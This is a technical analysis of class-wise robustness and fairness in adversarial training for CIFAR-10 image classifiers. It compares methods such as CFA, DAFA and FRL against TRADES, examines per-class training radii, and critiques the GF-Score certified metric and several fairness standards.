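Wei and colleagues compared CFA with TRADES plus ordinary weight averaging on each class, using the best checkpoint and AutoAttack. With CFA, robust accuracy rose clearly for birds, cats, deer and frogs and fell slightly for horses and ships. Dogs, a hard class whose radius CFA also shrank in the PGD run, are in neither group. The spread in accuracy between classes narrowed from 0.17 to 0.15. Wei and colleagues call this a variance, but a variance of 0.15 would mean a standard deviation of 39 percentage points, so the figures must be standard deviations.

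Lee and colleagues report DAFA's class-by-class results only in a chart, and comment only on the improvement in hard classes. The losses in the other classes can still be estimated from the averages. Average robust accuracy fell by 0.75 points, which is 7.5 points summed over ten classes. If cats were the worst class in every TRADES network, they gained at least 9.2 points, so the other nine classes lost at least 16.7 points between them, or 1.9 points each on average.

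The same calculation for the other methods gives an upper limit on how well the nine other classes did:

| Compared with | Method | Change in average | Change in worst class | Other nine classes, at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | FRL | −5.1 | +4.5 | −6.2 each |
| TRADES | WAT | −3.5 | +7.2 | −4.7 each |
| TRADES | DAFA | −0.8 | +9.2 | −1.9 each |
| TRADES | CFA | +1.0 | +6.3 | +0.4 each |
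| TRADES with weight averaging | DAFA with weight averaging | 0.0 | +7.8 | −0.9 each |
| TRADES with weight averaging | CFA | +0.2 | +5.5 | −0.4 each |

When the baseline also uses weight averaging, the other nine classes lose at least 0.4 points each on average under CFA. This loss is not apparent when the baseline lacks weight averaging. The result agrees with the small losses for horses and ships, and qualifies the claim by Wei and colleagues that CFA improves fairness without harming other classes. FRL harms the other classes by far the most and helps the worst class the least.

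The losses are probably uneven. After DAFA, no class averaged below 30.5% robust accuracy, so any other class that started below that level must also have gained, and the remaining classes must have lost more. Deer may have gained, since their robust accuracy was only 25.3% in the PGD-trained network of Xu and colleagues. DAFA takes most from the animals that the network confuses with cats, so those that started with higher robust accuracy probably account for much of the loss.

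The three methods also lower average accuracy on clean (unattacked) images. On its own schedule, CFA averaged 79.8% clean accuracy, against 84.1% for TRADES. The radii and regularization strengths account for 2.4 points of this loss, and CFA's averaging accounts for nearly all the rest, since ordinary averaging left clean accuracy almost unchanged. On the shared schedule, CFA fell to 76.8% on average and from 65.7% to 60.0% on the worst class. DAFA lost only 0.4 points of average clean accuracy there, and its worst class gained 2.2 points. FRL lost 1.3 points on average but raised the worst class by 5.6, so it would be the best of the three for a user who worries more about ordinary mistakes on hard classes than about attacks.

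## Does a smaller training radius leave a hard class less protected?

An attacker who can choose a target will pick the class that is easiest to fool. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, point out that this is especially dangerous when the vulnerable class is a critical one, such as "human" in autonomous driving. CFA uses the weakest training attacks on the classes that are easiest to fool. With PGD training, if cats have a training robust accuracy of 25%, CFA alters cat images by at most 6/255, although a real attacker may alter them by 8/255 or more. If attacks on cats start to succeed more often, CFA weakens the training attack on cats further.

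A class's protection depends on its own training radius, the radii of neighbouring classes and the features the network learns. A smaller radius for cats is therefore not necessarily a serious fault, and only an attack on the finished network can show whether it leaves them less protected.

### The worst class at 8/255

At the usual test radius, CFA made the worst class more robust. With PGD training, its robust accuracy rose from 20.1% to 24.4%. A class can gain robust accuracy simply because the network classifies more of its clean images correctly. Dividing worst-class robust accuracy by worst-class clean accuracy helps to rule this out, since it gives roughly the share of correctly classified images that withstand the attack. These are the shares for the best checkpoints of Wei and colleagues:

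| | No weight averaging | Ordinary weight averaging | CFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 31% | 35% | 38% |
| FAT | 25% | 27% | 32% |
| TRADES | 32% | 37% | 40% |

With PGD training, the worst class's clean accuracy hardly changed (63.9% without CFA, 64.6% with it), so the gain need not come from clean accuracy. But ordinary weight averaging accounts for about half of the gain with PGD training and more than half with TRADES.

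The class with the lowest clean accuracy may also not be the one with the lowest robust accuracy. The division then overstates the share, because it uses a clean accuracy that is too low for the least robust class. For example, if CFA's least robust class were deer, with a clean accuracy of 75%, the true share would be 33% instead of 38%, and most of the improvement over PGD training would disappear.

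Lee and colleagues reran CFA and separated the effect of weight averaging from that of its other components. With TRADES, the class radii and regularization strengths raised the share from 30% to 34%. When both networks used ordinary weight averaging, the class-specific settings raised it from 33% to 35%. These gains are small, but there is no sign that the worst class lost protection at 8/255.

Larger radii for hard classes had a similar effect. DAFA's radii, without its loss weights, raised the share from 32% to 35% on a variant of the 18-layer network and from 36% to 40% on WRN28. With PGD training, these radii lowered worst-class robust accuracy, but the share stayed at 28% because clean accuracy fell in about the same proportion. This proportional drop fits Lee and colleagues' explanation that a third class takes over part of the region around the clean images.

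### Why the two-class model predicts a loss

In the boundary-shift model, the class with the smaller radius always does worse. Lee and colleagues' test on birds and cats matched the model's prediction for both TRADES and PGD training, so the criticism of CFA seems to hold when there are only two classes.

With ten classes, CFA shrinks the radii of neighbouring hard classes together, which may explain why the loss does not appear. Suppose cats have a training robust accuracy of 25%, dogs 35% and cars 70%. With PGD training, their radii are 6/255, 6.8/255 and 9.6/255. In the model, a boundary moves by half the difference between the two radii, so the boundary with dogs moves 0.4/255 towards the cats and the boundary with cars moves 1.8/255. The network rarely mistakes cats for cars, so few mistakes occur where the shift is larger. Most occur at the boundary with dogs, where the model predicts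 only a small loss that a gain from preserving useful features could outweigh.

A direct test would shrink the radius for cats and keep the other nine classes at 8/255. Xu and colleagues changed the radius for deer alone, but they only enlarged it.

### Attacks larger than 8/255

Robust accuracy at 8/255 is one point on a curve. For an image $x$, let $m(x)$ be the smallest change that makes the network give a wrong answer, with $m(x)=0$ if the answer is already wrong. The robust accuracy of class $k$ at test radius $r$ is then

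$$R_k(r)=\Pr\big(m(x)>r\;\big|\;y=k\big)$$

At $r=0$, robust accuracy is the class's clean accuracy. The area under the whole curve of robust accuracy against $r$ is the average of $m(x)$ over the class. Robust accuracy can't rise as $r$ grows, so a result at 8/255 sets an upper limit for larger attacks. If CFA's worst class has a robust accuracy of 24.4% at 8/255, its robust accuracy at 12/255 is 24.4% or less. The result at 8/255 doesn't show whether CFA would still be ahead of PGD training at 12/255.

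The order of two networks can change along the curve, as it does in the toy model that Wei and colleagues offer in support of CFA. The table uses the same values as their illustration and follows the hard class over several test radii:

| Test radius | No attack in training | Training radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.4% | 70.8% |
| 0.2 | 70.1% | 70.2% |
| 0.4 | 65.4% | 69.7% |
| 0.8 | 53.9% | 67.9% |

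For the hard class, a small training radius is better than a large one against small attacks but worse against large attacks. The curves cross because a stronger training attack changes which features the classifier relies on. They would never cross in the boundary-shift model, where moving the boundary away from a class makes every point of that class harder to push across. If CFA helps cats mainly by preserving useful but fragile features, its advantage could shrink or reverse at larger attack radii. The toy model cannot show whether 8/255 is below or above the crossing point for real networks, and it uses the same training radius for both classes.

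The main comparisons of class-budget methods use a single test radius per dataset. Comparing datasets with different test radii would not isolate the effect of the test radius, because the classes and networks also differ.

*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* reports results for each class under three different attacks. Its training method, CODAT, clearly raised the scores for cats and deer and slightly lowered them for some of the easy classes. But using several attacks mainly checks whether a weak attack has inflated the scores, so it can't replace testing at a range of radii.

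The closest evidence comes from Ma and colleagues, who attacked networks trained with one radius for all classes, using an attack radius of 16/255. The networks did worse on cats as the training radius grew, which if anything is evidence against the claim that a smaller radius leaves a hard class less protected. However, the attack took only one step, and the training radius had grown for the other classes too.

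None of these experiments shows how well a network trained with class budgets protects each class over a range of test radii. Evaluators could measure this without new training by attacking the trained CFA and baseline networks at, say, 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255 and reporting results for each class. FAB, the part of AutoAttack that looks for the smallest successful change, could also estimate $m(x)$ for each image. Its estimates would be upper limits, since a better attack might find a smaller change.

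### Certified scores by class

A certified bound does not depend on a particular attack, because it is a proof that no change below a certain size alters the prediction. Xu and colleagues found a similar gap between classes when they used randomized smoothing, a certified method that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer.

Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, propose a certified score for each class that needs no attack and no retraining. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the score is

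$$g(x)=\sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\Big\{\sigma(f(x))_y-\max_{j\ne y}\sigma(f(x))_j,\;0\Big\}$$

Here σ turns the network's outputs into values between 0 and 1. The score is proportional to the correct class's value minus the highest value among the other classes, and is zero if the network is wrong. Shah and colleagues average the score over the images of each class, and present it as a lower bound on the $\ell_2$ length of the change needed to alter the prediction. The $\ell_2$ length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values.

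Shah and colleagues computed the scores for 17 CIFAR-10 networks and 5 ImageNet networks. Cats had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks, and dogs in the other four. Because the networks were trained with a variety of methods, the researchers attribute this pattern to properties of the data, such as the visual similarity of cats and dogs.

None of the 22 networks used class budgets. The closest is one trained with MMA, which sets a distance for each image and tends to attack cats less in training. It scored 0.039 for cats and 0.086 on average. An adversarially trained network with similar overall robustness, listed as Rice2020, scored 0.031 for cats and 0.117 on average. Cats did no worse with MMA, but the difference of 0.008 is far too small to interpret, because the error margin that Shah and colleagues prove for the class scores is 0.069 with 1,000 images per class.

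A more basic problem is that the score depends on the temperature, a constant by which Shah and colleagues divide the outputs before applying σ. Changing the temperature doesn't change any prediction, so it can't change how far an attacker has to alter an image. But raising it from 1 to 2.7 lowered the average score of one CIFAR-10 network from 0.488 to 0.304 and raised that of another from 0.105 to 0.173.

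When σ is the softmax, as it is for ImageNet, the correct class's lead approaches 1 for every correctly classified image as the temperature approaches zero. A class's score therefore approaches 1.25 times its clean accuracy, regardless of its robustness. Hard classes already have lower clean accuracy, so a low score for cats may be a poor measure of their vulnerability to attacks. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be loose for networks with poorly calibrated confidence. I would trust a measurement of minimum attack distances more than this score for judging CFA.

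### When a large change alters the true label

The argument so far rests on the assumption that an image of a cat altered by 8/255 still shows a cat. If the change is large enough to make people see a dog, the network should change its answer too. A smaller radius could then be correct, especially for classes that lie close together.

Suppose $x$ is an image of class $i$ and $x'$ an image of class $j$. A network can give the right label everywhere within both training radii only if

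$$\epsilon_i+\epsilon_j<\|x-x'\|_\infty$$

If the radii around two images from different classes overlap, some image lies within both, and training requires two different labels for it. Avoiding this limits the sum of the two radii but doesn't determine which class should have the smaller one. When cats and dogs are both hard, CFA reduces their sum, to 12.8/255 in the example with PGD training. In the three-class example for DAFA, their sum is 17.0/255, slightly above the usual 16/255.

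*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) tested for such label changes by altering 100 handwritten digits so that people would read a different digit while the classifier kept its original answer. The attack succeeded 55% of the time when it limited the number of changed pixels, and 21% of the time when it limited the largest change to any pixel, as in an $\ell_\infty$ attack. A classifier trained to resist perturbations had learned to ignore changes that matter, so it agreed with the new human label on 38% of the successful examples, compared with 54% for an ordinary classifier.

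These results don't carry over directly to photographs at 8/255. Radii for handwritten digits are usually around 0.3 of the full brightness range, almost ten times 8/255. A CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat and one of a dog would violate the condition at 8/255 only if none of their 3,072 colour values differed by more than 16 steps. Two separate photographs are very unlikely to match that closely. But this doesn't settle the question, because an altered cat could look like a dog without resembling any particular photograph in the dataset.

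Some evidence suggests that a perturbation within 8/255 can change the class people see. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) shows attacks within this limit that make a house look like a road and the sea look like a mountain. It argues that researchers should reconsider the assumption that such perturbations never change the perceived class. These two examples don't show how often this happens, and neither involves animals.

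*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a larger study of human judgments under the heading "Invalid Adversarial Data". Three members of the research group labelled 2,629 CIFAR-10 images that AutoAttack had altered and their best network had misclassified, along with the clean version of each. The clean versions matter because CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and a person may mistake a blurry cat for a dog before any attack. To justify a smaller radius for cats, such a study would have to show that people switch from "cat" to "dog" more often than they switch between other classes. It would also need to include altered images that the network classified correctly, since a robust network may still classify an image as a cat when people no longer see one.

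A perturbation of 8/255 might change the true label of a cat or dog image, but the case for a smaller radius is unproven. Even if it held, it would not support CFA's current rule, which shrinks a class's radius when the network does badly on it, whatever the reason. A class may be hard because its images vary a lot or because the network has learned the wrong features, and neither makes the true label change at a smaller perturbation.

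### Shrinking the test radius as well

If cats deserve a smaller training radius, it may seem consistent to give them a smaller test radius too. This would make the gap between classes look smaller without making the network any more robust. Suppose a finished network has a robust accuracy of 25% on cats and 70% on cars at 8/255. Cats gain 5 points for each 1/255 by which the attack shrinks, and cars lose 3 points for each 1/255 by which it grows:

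| Test radius for cats | Test radius for cars | Cats | Cars | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 8/255 | 25% | 70% | 45 points |
| 6/255 | 9.6/255 | 35% | 65% | 30 points |
| 3/255 | 14/255 | 50% | 52% | 2 points |

The network is the same in all three rows. An attacker who can alter a picture of a car by 8/255 can alter a picture of a cat by the same amount, and has no reason to stay within a smaller limit. Wei and colleagues avoided assuming such a limit by testing every class at the same radius. CFA sets its radii from training accuracies measured under class-specific limits, and those accuracies alone would understate how vulnerable the hard classes are.

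A smaller test radius would be legitimate where larger perturbations make people see a different class. Evaluators would have to set it from human judgments before training and use it for every method they compare. They should also report results at the common radius, so readers can see how much of an improvement comes from the easier test.

### Three standards of fairness

Whether unequal radii are fair depends partly on what fairness means. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* distinguishes robust fairness from the definitions common in other machine learning. Misclassifying a picture of a cat doesn't wrong the picture, but the gap between classes matters because people depend on some classes being recognized correctly. For example, pedestrians depend on cars recognizing humans.

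The objection to CFA assumes that fairness means training every class against the same attack. By this standard, larger radii for hard classes are as unfair as smaller ones. DAFA can even give a hard class a weak attack, as it did with dogs in the three-class example. Ordinary adversarial training meets the standard but leaves cats far less robust than cars, so the standard is a poor guide to how well the finished network protects each class.

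A second standard is equal robust accuracy, under which a change in either direction is acceptable if it narrows the gap. Philosophers raise a "levelling-down" objection to such standards, which can be met by making the better-off worse off even if nobody gains. In an extreme case, Xu and colleagues' normally trained network misclassified every test image under attack at 8/255, so all ten classes had an equal robust accuracy of 0%.

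The same problem affects some of the measures that Shah and colleagues propose. Their Robustness Disparity Index is the highest class score minus the lowest. Among the 17 CIFAR-10 networks, the index was smallest for the one listed as Wu2020 (0.11) and largest for Augustin2020 (0.43). But all ten classes scored higher in Augustin2020 than in Wu2020, including cats (0.218 compared with 0.062). The two networks are within a point of each other in robust accuracy on a public leaderboard, so this comparison illustrates a flaw in the index more than a real difference in protection. Augustin2020 is the more equal of the two by Shah and colleagues' version of the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the average.

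Shah and colleagues also combine the two concerns by subtracting half the index from the average class score. This doesn't prevent levelling down. With ten classes, lowering the best class's score by 0.10 lowers the average by 0.01 and the penalty by 0.05, as long as that class remains the best. The combined score therefore rises by 0.04, although no class has improved.

The third standard is to make the worst class as robust as possible. Shah and colleagues trace it to the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst-off group, and they measure it by the lowest class score. Levelling down doesn't count as an improvement under this standard, because harming cars doesn't raise the lowest score unless it helps the worst class. Hard classes should get whichever training radii, smaller or larger, give the best worst-class result, and which ones do may depend on the training loss.

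The last two standards can rank the same networks differently. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, average robust accuracy exceeded worst-class robust accuracy by 18.8 points with Fair Robust Learning and by 23.2 points with CFA, so Fair Robust Learning did better on equality. But CFA had higher robust accuracy both on its worst class (27.6% compared with 25.8%) and on average (by 6.1 points). Fair Robust Learning had the narrower gap only because its other classes were less robust.

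Considering only the worst class also has a drawback, because it would justify a large loss in nine classes for a tiny gain in the tenth. When Wei and colleagues say that Fair Robust Learning "could be seen as unfair to other classes", they are comparing those classes with their own earlier performance. None of the three standards includes that comparison. How much the losses matter depends on the attacker. An attacker who can choose the target will attack the weakest class, so its robustness matters most. If the attacker has to take whatever images come along, the losses in the other nine classes matter too.
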